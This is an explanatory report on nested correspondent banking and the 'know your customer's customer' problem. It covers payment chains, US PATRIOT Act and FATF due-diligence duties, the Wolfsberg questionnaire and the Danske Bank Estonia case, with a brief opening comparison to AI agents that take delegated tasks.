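# Nested correspondent banking, the know-your-customer's-customer problem, and what they imply for AI agents that accept delegated tasks

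## How a payment passes through several banks and what each can see

In correspondent banking, one bank, the correspondent, holds an account for another bank, the respondent, and makes payments through it. Most cross-border payments are made this way, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), an international group of central banks. The respondent uses the account for its customers as well as for itself, so the correspondent routinely moves money for people and firms it has no relationship with. Some respondents also let other banks use the account. Bankers call these other banks nested, or downstream. They have no account of their own with the correspondent, which may not know which banks they are and knows even less about their customers.

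Governments still expect the correspondent to help keep criminal money out of the payments it processes. Banks and regulators have spent at least two decades working out how a bank can do that without knowing whose money it is moving. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, now face a version of this problem. An agent may receive a task from a second agent that received it from a third, and have no way to identify the person or firm whose request started it.

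### How the money moves

A bank can hold dollar deposits for its customers without being able to send dollars to the United States on its own. Large dollar transfers between banks run over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve Banks operate, or CHIPS, which a group of banks owns. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes the manual that US bank examiners use, explains in *Funds Transfers* that CHIPS is open to banking organisations with a regulated US presence, and Fedwire mainly to institutions that can hold an account at the Federal Reserve. A small commercial bank abroad usually meets neither condition. Some American banks also need a correspondent. U.S. Treasury's *Chapter 7500 Credit Gateway*, a set of instructions for paying the federal government, directs any bank without a Federal Reserve account to use a correspondent that has one.

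A bank without this access can keep a deposit at a bank that has it. The bank that owns the money calls the deposit a nostro ("ours") account, and the bank that holds the money calls it a vostro ("yours") account, according to AUSTRAC's *Correspondent banking relationships*, a guide from Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator.

Consider a trading company abroad that owes a US supplier 250,000 dollars. The company banks with a small local bank. The local bank keeps a dollar account at a larger regional bank, and the regional bank keeps one at a correspondent in New York. The supplier has its account at a different US bank. Suppose that the company already holds dollars, that nobody charges a fee, and that the local bank has 3 million dollars at the regional bank, which in turn has 40 million in New York. The entries then follow the pattern that CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) sets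 out, with one extra bank in the line:

1. The local bank takes 250,000 dollars off the company's balance. It also marks down its "mirror account", its own record of what it holds at the regional bank, and sends the regional bank a payment message.
2. The regional bank debits the local bank's account, which falls to 2.75 million dollars. It marks down its own record of its New York balance and sends a message to New York.
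3. The New York bank debits the regional bank's account, which falls to 39.75 million. It then orders a Fedwire transfer, and the Federal Reserve moves 250,000 dollars from the New York bank's account to that of the supplier's bank.
4. The supplier's bank credits the supplier.

If the supplier banked with the New York correspondent, that bank could complete the third step with a second entry in its own books, without using a payment system. Either way, no dollars cross a border. The local bank's dollars are a claim on the regional bank, and the regional bank's dollars are a claim on the New York correspondent, so the New York ledger lists the regional bank but not the local one.

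SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment instructions, does not move funds. Banks do that by debiting and crediting accounts. The New York bank's ledger alone would show only the amount, the regional bank's name and the name of the supplier's bank. Anything the New York bank learns about the trading company comes from text that other banks wrote.

### Ordinary, nested and payable-through accounts

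In an ordinary correspondent account, the respondent's customers have no direct access to the account. They instruct their own bank, which instructs the correspondent. The example would take this form if the company banked directly with the regional bank, which holds the New York account. It is nested because another bank is between the company and the regional bank. The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022), guidance from an association of large international banks, illustrates nesting with a regional savings bank that offers correspondent services to local savings banks.

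A payable-through account lets the respondent's customers use the correspondent account directly. The regional bank would give the company a chequebook for the New York account, which the company could use to pay its supplier. FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts* describes accounts with several hundred or even thousands of signatories. They can write cheques and make deposits in the United States like any other account holder, but the US bank might never put them through its own account-opening checks. FFIEC reports that some US banks have asked only for a copy of each user's signature card. A user's subaccount can also split into further subaccounts for other people, which adds layers that the signature cards do not show.

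A correspondent could find out more about the users of a payable-through account than about the users of a nested one. Payable-through users deal directly with the New York bank, which can refuse their cheques until it knows who they are. In a nested arrangement, the New York bank hears only from the regional bank.

### What the banks are looking for

Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidelines for banks and their supervisors, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), adopt this definition from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards in this field. UNDP's *Anti Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy* gives the usual three-stage account. Launderers put the proceeds into the financial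 system (placement), transfer and convert them to distance the money from its source (layering), and return them to the legitimate economy as apparently clean funds.

A bank in the middle of a chain may see only the layering stage of money laundering. Suppose the trading company is a front and its 250,000 dollars began as drug money. A teller at the local bank that took in the cash might have noticed how much there was. By the time the payment reaches New York, it is an electronic transfer from a company to a supplier, much like thousands of lawful ones. The FFIEC also says that unusual activity is harder to detect at the later stages because the transactions may appear legitimate.

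The main defence is customer due diligence, which means identifying a customer, its owners and its business, and keeping that knowledge current. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidelines, a bank verifies the customer's identity from reliable, independent documents and looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank also asks what the relationship is for and how large and regular the customer's transactions will be. It uses the answers to build a profile that helps it recognise unusual payments. If a company imports 20,000 dollars' worth of machine parts a month, for example, a transfer of 250,000 dollars stands out, but only to a bank that has a profile to compare it with.

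Sanctions screening is a narrower check that compares names and places in a bank's records with official lists of people, organisations and countries the law forbids the bank to deal with. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* describes it as comparing one string of text with another, which may produce an alert for a person to confirm or dismiss. Banks screen customers when they take them on and at intervals afterwards. They also screen transactions, often before completing a cross-border payment. Screening misses some matches because of different spellings, alphabets and aliases. In the example, the local bank can screen the company's owners because it has their names on file. The New York bank can screen only the names in the message, so it may miss a sanctioned owner if the company itself is not listed.

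### What each bank knows

The table below assumes that everyone behaves well, meaning that the regional bank has told the New York bank that it serves other banks, and each bank passes on the full message it received.

| Bank | About the company | About the other banks | About the purpose of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bank | Verified identity and owners; line of business; usual payments | The regional bank, where it has its account; the supplier's bank, by name | Can ask the company for the invoice and compare it with past trade |
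| Regional bank | Name and account details from the message; no file of its own | The local bank, which is its customer; the New York bank | Any reference in the message; can question the local bank |
| New York correspondent | Name and account details from the message | The regional bank, which is its customer; that nested banks exist, and perhaps which; the supplier's bank | Any reference in the message; can question the regional bank, which must then ask the local bank |
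| Supplier's bank | Name from the message | The New York bank; little about the banks before it | Can ask the supplier for the invoice |

Of the four banks, only the first and last can ask a customer of their own for the invoice. The Wolfsberg Group acknowledges that correspondent banks typically have no direct relationship with the parties to a payment and are in no position to verify their identity or fully understand the transaction.

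A correspondent that finds a payment odd can send its respondent a request for information. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) lists questions it might ask, such as how long the customer has been with the respondent, what the account is for, who the beneficial owners are, where the funds came from, and why the two parties are trading. In an ordinary correspondent relationship, the respondent has the answers on file. Here the regional bank has a file on the local bank but none on the company, so it must ask the local bank and pass the answer back. FATF also describes the request as coming after the transaction is completed. A Fedwire payment is final once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank, so the supplier will probably have the money before the New York bank has its answer.

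### If the regional bank has not disclosed the local bank

The account entries would be the same if the regional bank had never told the New York bank that it serves other banks. Whether the New York bank could notice the undisclosed relationship would depend on how the regional bank fills in its message. If the message names the local bank, a careful reader in New York has a clue. If the regional bank leaves out the local bank and presents the company as its own customer, the payment looks like ordinary correspondent banking.

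The New York bank is then worse off than the table suggests, because it now holds a false belief instead of just lacking information. It may have examined the regional bank's customer checks thoroughly and found them good, so it will reasonably assume that they covered the trading company. In fact, the only bank that checked the company is one the New York bank has never heard of.

Undisclosed nesting can leave traces. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions* lists, as one indicator for examiners, traffic with countries where the respondent has no known business, in volumes well above what the correspondent expected. If the regional bank forecast 20 million dollars of payments a month from its home country, and the New York bank sees 35 million, much of it from a neighbouring state, the New York bank would have reason to ask why. A local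 bank in the regional bank's own city that sends a few payments a week would produce no such sign.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants respondent banks to disclose whether an account includes nested relationships, but a footnote adds that this does not require a list of them. The New York bank may therefore know that the regional bank serves other banks without knowing that this local bank is one of them. The local bank could in turn be carrying payments for a still smaller institution. CPMI publishes monthly payment-message data for more than 200 jurisdictions, but it notes that the chains behind individual payments cannot currently be identified from the data, so the statistics do not show how long those chains are.

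One apparent remedy is for the New York bank to investigate the trading company itself. The supposed duty to investigate every customer of every respondent is known as "know your customer's customer", or KYCC, but FATF says its standards do not require this.

### Why small banks nest

Forbidding nesting, another apparent remedy, would hurt small banks most, because every bank would need its own account in New York. A correspondent has to examine a respondent's owners, supervision and controls whether that respondent sends ten payments a month or ten thousand, and banks interviewed by CPMI said compliance costs had become the most common reason a relationship became unprofitable. A local bank with a handful of importers among its customers may never bring in enough business to cover those costs. A regional bank can pool the payments of many such banks into an account worth keeping open. The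 Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accordingly calls nested relationships an integral and generally legitimate part of correspondent banking. It says they can help small local banks reach the international financial system and can complete payments between banks that have no direct relationship.

Nesting may even mean that a better-placed bank does the checking. A regional bank that shares a country, a language and a supervisor with the local bank is likely to hear about a bad owner or a sham loan book before anyone in New York does. The Basel guidelines allow for this, since under them correspondents should consider whether nested banks are in the respondent's own jurisdiction. The regional bank's knowledge helps only if it acts on it, and it may have a reason not to, because it earns money from the local bank's payments.

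### Substitutes for direct knowledge

Since the New York bank cannot know the company as the local bank does, regulators and banks have developed four substitutes. The oldest is to check the intermediary. The New York bank studies the regional bank's ownership, supervision and controls, including how it chooses the banks it serves, and trusts that a careful respondent will choose careful banks. Much of the evidence comes from the regional bank's attestations, which are its own statements about its controls or customers. The Wolfsberg Group publishes a standard questionnaire for this purpose. Attestations are easy to collect, but a respondent with something to hide can give the same answers as an honest one.

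When information travels with the payment, the New York bank relies less on what the regional bank says about itself. The names of the company and the supplier go into the first message, and each bank passes them on, so the New York bank can at least screen them. This works as long as the local bank entered the correct names and nobody removed them along the way.

Monitoring flows requires the least from the other banks. FATF defines a correspondent relationship as ongoing and repetitive, so the account builds up a history, and the New York bank can look for payments that don't fit it without knowing the people behind them. This works less well in large accounts. A single trade payment of $250,000 looks unremarkable in an account that turns over $20 million a month, whoever sent it.

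When these methods leave too much doubt, the correspondent can still refuse to open the account, suspend transactions or close the account. FFIEC lists all three among the steps for a US bank that cannot complete its due diligence. Closing the regional bank's account would stop payments from the trading company and from every other customer and nested bank that used the account, until they found another way to pay in dollars.

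## What the law requires a correspondent bank to find out

Most of the duties that US law places on banks holding accounts for foreign banks come from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Congress already had evidence from *Correspondent Banking: A Gateway for Money Laundering*, which the Minority Staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2001) published in February of that year. Over a year, the staff, who worked for Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, subpoenaed documents from 19 US banks, surveyed 20 banks and wrote ten case histories of laundering through US correspondent accounts.

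### What the Senate investigators found

US banks generally took a valid foreign licence as proof that a bank was in good standing, but the case histories showed that a licence could be weak evidence of this. Hanover Bank was licensed in Antigua and Barbuda but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland. The Irish authorities did not know it had any connection with Ireland, and Antiguan regulators did not travel there to inspect it. M.A. Bank was licensed in the Cayman Islands but did its business in Argentina from the offices of related companies, without the Argentine authorities knowing. Both were shell banks, meaning banks with no physical presence in any country.

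Some of these banks reached the United States by nesting. Hanover, for example, reached Harris Bank International in New York through a bank in Jersey that had a correspondent account there. One offshore bank let at least half a dozen shell banks use its US accounts. One US bank discovered by chance that a foreign bank it would have turned away was using another foreign bank's account with it. According to the Minority Staff, US banks rarely asked their foreign clients whether they served other banks, and almost never knew the answer.

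US banks examined foreign banks that wanted to borrow from them, but looked much less closely at those that only paid fees for wire transfers and cheque clearing. This made commercial sense, since a loan puts the US bank's own money at risk and a wire transfer mostly doesn't. However, the fee-paying clients were the ones that could move criminal money in volume.

The case histories cannot show how common any of this was, because the staff chose them by starting from criminal indictments. The survey is better evidence of weak checks, since the banks had good reason to present themselves well. Two banks said they would not open accounts for offshore or shell banks, then changed their answers when the staff showed them they already had such clients. Of the 17 banks that could say how often they had noticed possible laundering by a correspondent client between 1995 and 1999, seven said they never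 had. At US-owned banks, each manager handled an average of 40 or 50 foreign and domestic banks.

The US government's International Information Programs (2001) reported that on the day the findings were published, Levin promised legislation to bar accounts for shell banks and to make US banks scrutinize offshore banks more closely. At a hearing a month later, Levin (2001) described the problem in a way that also applies to nesting. He said in *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that criminals could do indirectly, through a foreign bank's account, what they could not readily do directly.

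Congress passed the PATRIOT Act that October, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The attacks probably explain why it passed so quickly, but its correspondent banking provisions closely follow the Senate staff's analysis. The staff had named three kinds of high-risk bank: shell banks, offshore banks, and banks licensed by countries that did not cooperate against money laundering. Section 313 bans accounts for shell banks. Section 312 requires a due diligence programme for all foreign correspondent accounts, with extra scrutiny for offshore banks and banks licensed by uncooperative countries.

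### The programme for every foreign account

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes these rules, did not settle the general duties under Section 312 until January 2006. Banks had objected that the definition of a correspondent account was too broad and wanted it to exclude, for example, accounts that a foreign bank uses only for its own money. FinCEN's *Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2006) kept the broad definition and cited the Senate report as a reason. One bank in the report had mixed customers' money with its own, so that a customer's dealings looked like the bank's. To offset this breadth, FinCEN let banks fit the depth of their inquiries to the risk and excluded one-off and infrequent transactions.

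The general programme is now in the Code of Federal Regulations at 31 CFR 1010.610(a). A US bank must first work out whether the foreign bank belongs to a class that needs enhanced due diligence. It must then assess the risk of the account, considering, as appropriate:

- the foreign bank's business and the markets it serves;
- the type and purpose of the account, and the activity the US bank should expect in it;
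- how long the two banks have dealt with each other, and in what way;
- the supervision and anti-money-laundering rules in the country that licensed the foreign bank, and, where information is reasonably available, in the home country of any company that owns it;
- what the US bank knows or can reasonably find out about the foreign bank's own record.

Finally, the US bank must apply controls that match the risk, including a periodic review of the account. FFIEC tells examiners that the review ordinarily need not cover every transaction, but it must be enough for the bank to judge whether the amount and kind of activity fit what it learned about the account's purpose.

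In the running example, the New York bank must know a good deal about the regional bank and periodically check that the account's activity matches the forecast. It need not examine the trading company, and its review may never cover the 250,000-dollar payment. The factors also leave much to judgement, so two banks could study the same respondent, reach different views of its home supervisor, set very different controls, and both comply.

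### Three kinds of licence that bring extra duties

The rules for enhanced due diligence apply when a foreign bank operates under any of these:

- an offshore licence, which bars the bank from doing business with the citizens of the country that issued it, or in that country's currency;
- a licence from a country that an international body has designated as uncooperative against money laundering, if the United States belongs to the body and agrees with the designation;
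- a licence from a country that the Treasury has designated for special measures over money laundering, a power that comes from Section 311 of the Act.

For these banks, the US bank must take reasonable steps to do three further things. It must scrutinise the account more closely, which can mean obtaining information about the foreign bank's anti-money-laundering programme and monitoring its transactions. If the foreign bank's shares are not publicly traded, the US bank must also identify everyone who owns or controls 10 percent or more of any class of shares. The rule counts family members, out to first cousins, as one person, so the US bank would have to identify two cousins who each own 6 percent of the same class.

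The US bank must also find out whether the foreign bank holds accounts for other foreign banks that use the US account. If it does, the US bank must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to assess and reduce the risk, including, "as appropriate", the names of those banks. The Senate staff had found that US banks were failing to ask about such accounts.

However, it is compulsory only for the three classes. Suppose the regional bank in the example has an ordinary commercial licence from a country that isn't on any list. The New York bank must still assess the account's risk, and FFIEC says nesting may be relevant to that assessment, but the manual lets the bank decide whether to request disclosure. The extra duties depend on the licence and the country that issued it, so a respectable bank in a well-supervised country can carry payments for dozens of smaller banks without triggering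 them. A US bank can still choose to apply the enhanced measures, and FFIEC expects some accounts outside the three classes to need them.

### Shell banks and the power to demand records

Section 313 forbids US banks to hold accounts for foreign shell banks. For every other foreign bank's account, it requires them to take reasonable steps to make sure that the account isn't being used to serve a nested shell bank. Shell banks that belong to a supervised bank with a real office are exempt. Without the second requirement, the ban would have done little about the shell banks that the Senate staff found using other banks' accounts.

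FATF considers a bank physically present in a country only if its "meaningful mind and management" is there. A local agent or a few junior staff are not enough, so Hanover Bank would have failed this test even with a nameplate and a receptionist in Antigua.

Section 319 requires a US bank to keep on file who owns the foreign bank and who in the United States can accept legal papers on its behalf. It also lets the Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena the foreign bank's records relating to the account. If the foreign bank neither hands them over nor contests the demand in court, either official can order the US bank to end the relationship within ten business days. The government can therefore reach customer files that the correspondent never collected. Nesting weakens this power too. A subpoena to the regional bank would produce its file on the local bank, but the local bank holds the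 file on the trading company and has no US account that the government could order closed.

### When the bank cannot get answers

A US bank's programme must include procedures for cases in which it cannot carry out due diligence properly. These must cover when the bank should refuse to open an account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report with the government, or close the account. The regulation does not require the bank to close an account whenever an inquiry fails. If the regional bank took two months to answer a question about its owners, the New York bank might suspend the regional bank's payments, report it, or give it more time, depending on the rules it had written in advance.

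The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggests that, short of ending the relationship, a correspondent can limit the services it offers, monitor payments in real time, test samples of them or visit the respondent. The committee also wants senior management to decide whether a relationship with significant new risks continues, and contracts to include notice periods so that a respondent has time to find another way to pay. US rules do not require a written contract, though banks commonly have reasons to want one.

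### The international standard

Outside the United States, national rules mostly build on FATF's Recommendation 13. Governments put it into their own law, and FATF assesses how well they have done so. CFATF, the Caribbean regional body that works alongside FATF, publishes a text of it. On top of ordinary customer due diligence, a bank entering a cross-border correspondent relationship has to:

1. gather enough information to understand the respondent's business fully, and determine from public information its reputation, the quality of its supervision, and whether it has faced an investigation or regulatory action over money laundering or terrorist financing;
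2. assess the respondent's controls against both;
3. get approval from senior management before opening a new relationship;
4. clearly understand which institution is responsible for what;
5. where customers have direct access to the account, be satisfied that the respondent has done due diligence on them and can supply the results on request.

The recommendation also bans relationships with shell banks, and requires correspondents to satisfy themselves that respondents do not let shell banks use their accounts.

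The standard is stricter than US law in one respect, because the five measures apply to all cross-border relationships, not just the riskiest classes. Under FATF's guidance, a bank may never use simplified checks when it processes payments for a foreign respondent's customers. The correspondent should confirm that someone independent audits the respondent's controls, and for riskier relationships it may need to read the audit, interview the respondent's compliance officers or visit the respondent. It can get the information from the respondent, often through an industry questionnaire, but has to verify it.

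Apart from the clause on shell banks, Recommendation 13 does not mention nesting. FATF dealt with it in the 2016 guidance, which is not binding. Under the guidance, the respondent has to tell the correspondent that nested relationships exist, and the correspondent has to understand where the nested banks do business and what transactions their customers make. The respondent must also include everyone involved in a payment in its payment instructions. In the example, the message that reaches New York should name the local bank and the trading company.

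FATF expects the correspondent to have its own means of detecting nested relationships that the respondent has not disclosed, and to act on what it finds. It also expects the correspondent to examine the respondent's controls over the nested banks it does disclose, including whether the respondent reviews their transactions by hand or by computer, how accurate any automated review is, and whether the respondent has enough staff.

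It is less clear how much this tells the correspondent, since it need not get a list of the nested banks. The Basel Committee suggests that correspondents consider the number, type and location of these banks, and whether the respondent offers them correspondent services or only handles their own money. The New York bank might learn that the regional bank serves 14 small savings banks, all in its home country, and that some of them send payments for customers. That would help the New York bank judge whether the account's traffic makes sense, but not notice that a crook owns one of the 14, which the regional bank would have to discover.

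### European law and recent changes

In the European Union, the Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015, as later amended, contains close equivalents of FATF's five measures and a ban on relationships with shell banks. The five measures apply only if the respondent is outside the Union. A German bank must take them when it opens an account for a bank in Singapore, but for a bank in Latvia it applies ordinary, risk-based due diligence. Because this is a directive, each member state has written its own version into national law. From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will replace those versions with a single set of rules that binds banks directly. It keeps special measures for correspondent relationships with banks outside the Union.

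The US due diligence rule and shell-bank ban were both still in place in November 2025, according to *Special Standards of Diligence; Prohibitions; and Special Measures*, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations. Under the Basel Committee's consolidated guidelines of January 2026, a correspondent still examines its respondent and not the respondent's customers. The Committee also tells banks to avoid "unnecessary de-risking or over-compliance" when they review these relationships, so a bank that asks for too much can also depart from the guidance.

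### Why direct access changes the duty

The law requires a correspondent bank to find out more when the respondent's customers can use the account themselves, an arrangement called a payable-through account. These accounts were already uncommon in 2000, when only six of the banks in the Senate survey offered them.

The treatment is stricter because the bank that has the trading company on file may not see a payment in time to stop it. In an ordinary account, that bank handles the payment before New York does and can stop it. If the company can write cheques on the New York account, a cheque may reach New York first. The company's bank can still review the payment afterwards, but the money may have gone.

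FATF's remedy is to make sure someone has checked the people who use the account. The correspondent may rely on the respondent's checks, but it must be satisfied that they are sound and that it can see the file on any user. FATF adds that the correspondent should have procedures to identify the ultimate user of the account, and that the respondent should monitor what users do with the account.

The US regulation requires more information but covers fewer foreign banks. Enhanced scrutiny of a payable-through account includes, as appropriate, learning from the foreign bank who has authority to direct transactions through the account, where the funds come from and who ultimately owns the funds. This is close to due diligence on the respondent's customers, which regulators say they do not generally require. But the explicit duty is part of the enhanced programme, so it applies only to the three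 classes of foreign bank. For any other foreign bank, the New York bank would have to decide under its general programme that the direct access was risky enough to justify the same questions.

### A company that writes its own payment files

Some arrangements are hard to place on either side of the line. Suppose the trading company has grown and now banks directly with the regional bank. Every morning it prepares a file of 200 payments in the format the New York bank accepts and sends it to the regional bank, which forwards it to New York without reading it.

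Read literally, FATF's description makes this an ordinary account. FATF describes indirect access as customers acting through instructions "delivered to the respondent institution", and the company does deliver its file to the regional bank. The fact that nobody reads the file does not by itself give the company direct access. Banks process huge numbers of payments without a person looking at them, and if that were enough to create direct access, nearly every correspondent account would be payable-through.

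The regional bank's ability to stop a payment matters more. Its computers might check the company's balance, debit its account, screen the 200 names and reject any instruction that fails. The regional bank has then made a decision about each payment, even though no employee was involved, and the New York bank is acting on its own customer's instructions. If the regional bank does none of this and the New York bank pays whatever is in the file, the company can spend from the New York account about as freely as if it had a chequebook. The US definition of a payable-through account covers a foreign bank that lets its customers do banking business "either directly or through a subaccount". If that definition is read according to substance, the company is doing so directly, and the regional bank is only passing on its instructions.

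The New York bank's duties depend on the account's label. If the account is ordinary, the bank has no specific duty to learn about the company. If it is payable-through, FATF expects the bank to be able to identify the company as the user and get the company's file on request. If the regional bank also has an offshore licence, the US rule would direct the New York bank to find out about the individual employees who can release the morning file and the owners of the money.

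A bank that did its general due diligence well might never need to decide whether the account is payable-through. FATF expects correspondents to understand how a respondent will offer the account to its customers, and asking about this directly should reveal the forwarding arrangement before the first file arrives. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision makes the respondent responsible for verifying the sender information on each payment, so if the regional bank forwards files unchecked, its controls are defective whatever kind of account it has. The New York bank could insist on automated checks at the regional bank, or treat the account as payable-through and ask for the company's file.

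The problem is worse if the morning file comes from the local bank, because each of the 200 payments may then belong to a different customer, and the regional bank knows none of them. The New York bank would learn only another bank's name by identifying the account's user. It would in effect be acting as the local bank's correspondent without having examined the local bank's owners, supervisor or controls.

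## Relying on the respondent's own answers

Most of what the New York bank can learn about the regional bank's controls comes from the regional bank's own statements. If the regional bank says it verifies the owners of every company it serves, the New York bank can rely on that statement instead of checking for itself. Nesting adds another layer of trust, because the regional bank may know about the local bank's controls only from the local bank's own answers.

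The usual form for these statements is the Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of twelve banks. The group first met in 2000 to draft anti-money-laundering guidelines for private banking.

### How one form replaced many

The Wolfsberg Group's first questionnaire for correspondent banks, in 2004, had 27 questions, and a 2014 revision added one more. Most banks posted a completed copy on their websites, but according to *The Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) Publication Guidance* (2018), correspondents eventually stopped learning much from these copies. Regulators wanted more detail, so the big clearing banks wrote longer questionnaires of their own. A respondent with accounts at five correspondents might have to give much the same facts five times in different words.

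In 2015 CPMI recommended a common set of data that every bank should be ready to provide. The Wolfsberg Group combined its members' questionnaires with those of two KYC utilities, services that collect due diligence data from banks and share it with other banks. It removed duplicates and questions that produced documents nobody reviewed. The new questionnaire came out in October 2017. Sayre (2018) counted 110 questions in the February 2018 version, about four times as many as before.

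The current version, the Wolfsberg Group's *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ) V1.4* (2023), has 132 numbered items in 14 sections, and many of them have several parts. The first two sections cover the bank's ownership and its products. The others cover:

- the overall programme against money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions breaches, with its written policies and risk assessments;
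- bribery and corruption;
- customer due diligence;
- monitoring and reporting of suspicious activity;
- the information that travels with payments, and sanctions screening;
- staff training, compliance testing and audit;
- fraud, which the group added in 2023.

Some of the questions are quite specific. A respondent has to state whether non-residents make up at least 10 percent of its customers or bring in more than 10 percent of its revenue and, if so, name the five countries where most of them live. It also has to state whether it monitors transactions by hand, by computer or both, and when it last calibrated the software.

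### Nested banks on the form

Question 19 covers nesting. The regional bank would state whether it offers correspondent services to domestic banks, whether it lets those banks serve others in turn, and whether it has a process for identifying such arrangements. It would then answer similar questions about foreign banks, and about money transmitters and other payment firms.

The New York bank could learn from these answers that a payment may have passed through two or more other institutions before reaching the regional bank. It would not learn how many nested banks there are, what they are called or where they operate unless the regional bank volunteered this in the comment box. A regional bank that serves two savings banks in its own city could give the same answers as one that serves 140 across the country.

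Under the Wolfsberg Group's 2022 principles, as under the FATF and Basel guidance, the correspondent should also look into what kinds of institution the respondent serves and how well it checks them. The New York bank would need to ask about most of this separately. In its *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0*, the group allows additional questions but asks banks not to insert them into the template, so that the form stays the same for everyone.

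### Signatures and registries

The completed form needs two signatures, one from the head of the respondent's correspondent banking business, or an equivalent, and one from its chief anti-money-laundering or financial crime officer. Each certifies that the answers are complete and correct "to my honest belief". The respondent also commits to updating the form at least every 18 months.

The form covers one legal entity, including its branches. British and American regulators had asked for this because banks used to answer for a whole international group at once. At the end of each section, the bank confirms that its answers hold for all its branches or lists the exceptions. If a branch's business differs materially from that of its head office, the branch can fill in its own form.

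The respondent can send the form directly to each correspondent or file it with a KYC utility. HSBC's *AML CBDDQ Questionnaire* (2023), for example, is a copy of the answers from HSBC's US bank, extracted from a registry run by SWIFT. The Wolfsberg Group called for an international registry of this kind in 2002. The group does not require banks to publish their answers, partly because criminals could use the details to get around a bank's controls.

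The main argument for this system is its low cost. A respondent can answer once for all its correspondents, and a correspondent can examine hundreds of respondents without sending staff to each one. Answers to the same question are also easier to compare. If 40 respondents in one region report automated monitoring and one reports monitoring by hand, the New York bank can examine that one first. Signatures also give the respondent and its senior staff a reason to be careful, since they may be held responsible for a false statement.

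### Having a control and using it

Most of the questions are about whether a control exists. Suppose the regional bank has a written policy of verifying the owners of every company, but its staff skip this for customers in a hurry. The bank can still truthfully say it has the policy. To find out whether staff follow it, the New York bank would need different evidence, such as 30 customer files picked at random, a log of what staff did about suspicious payments, or the findings of the regional bank's supervisor.

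The respondent reports how often auditors examine its programme, which parts they cover, and whether it follows up adverse findings. But these are still the respondent's own statements about its audits, so a correspondent that wants to know what the auditors found has to ask for the report.

The Wolfsberg Group treats a completed questionnaire as only the first step in assessing a respondent. Its 2022 principles, like FATF's guidance, direct the correspondent to check the answers against other evidence, such as the respondent's regulatory record and interviews with its staff. Someone should also visit the respondent's premises, unless other measures are enough. Later reviews should compare how the respondent's programme works in practice with what the respondent said about it. Warning signs include unexplained jumps in payment volume and poor answers to requests for information.

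A Brazilian trade association has proposed having an independent auditing company validate the answers. The Wolfsberg Group's *Applying the Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire in Brazil* (2024) welcomed the idea. An auditor who tested the controls could provide evidence that a signature on the questionnaire doesn't, though how reliable that evidence was would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditor.

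### What Danske Bank told its correspondents

In 2007, Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian business, which it ran as a branch from 2008. Many of the business's customers lived outside Estonia, including in Russia, and these non-residents brought in more than half of the branch's profits over its lifetime. Many of them paid in dollars, so the branch needed accounts at US banks. Between 2007 and 2016, it moved about 160 billion dollars for them through three US banks.

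The fullest account of what Danske told these banks is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2022. No trial tested it, but a bank has little reason to admit to false statements it hadn't made. Prosecutors refer to the US banks by number. All three required information about the branch's controls, monitoring and customers before they would open or keep an account, and they also asked about particular payments and customers. The table compares some of the answers with the facts.

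| Date and recipient | Danske's answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008, Bank 1 | All customers had to meet staff in Estonia before opening an account | Representatives could open accounts for customers from Russia and other countries |
| December 2011, Bank 1 | Nothing to add about a shell company or its affiliates | The company's owner had three other accounts at the branch |
| October 2013, Bank 3 | The branch had no high-risk clients under its own policies | The executive who wrote this had co-written a 2012 memo that called the non-resident customers high risk |
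| October 2013, Bank 3 | The branch monitored transactions partly with its own automatic system | It had no such system |
| December 2014, Bank 3 | Internal auditors had rated the automatic system satisfactory | There was still no system, and auditors had reported serious gaps in monitoring that year |

The branch's answer about its policies on Bank 3's forms was harder to fault. It said it had approved policies requiring it to identify and verify the owners of its corporate customers. The policies existed in writing, but staff did not follow them. In 2007, Estonia's financial supervisor had similarly judged the branch's written policies mostly adequate but its actual oversight of non-residents inadequate. A correspondent that saw only the policies would have had little cause for concern.

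### When the US banks looked further

Besides collecting answers, Bank 1 sent people to Estonia in September 2008. Branch staff told the visitors several lies, but also admitted that they had no automated monitoring and that some customers were shell companies whose owners did not want to be known. The staff also said that when Bank 1 questioned a customer's payments, they would advise the customer to split its business among two or three companies to avoid Bank 1's attention.

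Bank 1 objected in writing. On a call that November, Danske executives replied that Bank 1 had misunderstood, and that the Estonian branch did not give such advice and would have automated monitoring by the end of 2009. Bank 1 had obtained good evidence by visiting, but it believed the assurances of more senior people instead. Danske never installed the system, and an executive at Bank 1 later said he would have ended the relationship had he known that monitoring was not automated. Between 2011 and 2013, the branch moved $34 billion for non-residents through Bank 1.

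Asking about individual customers did not solve the problem either. In early 2012 Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending payments for the shell company in the table. The branch replied that the company no longer had an account. This was true, but the company had closed the account itself, and its owner continued to operate through three other companies. After learning that the branch still served owners of companies Bank 1 had flagged, one Bank 1 employee changed the bank's procedures to require respondents to confirm in writing that they had dropped the owner as well as the company. The new question was harder to evade, but Bank 1 would still be relying on the respondent's answer.

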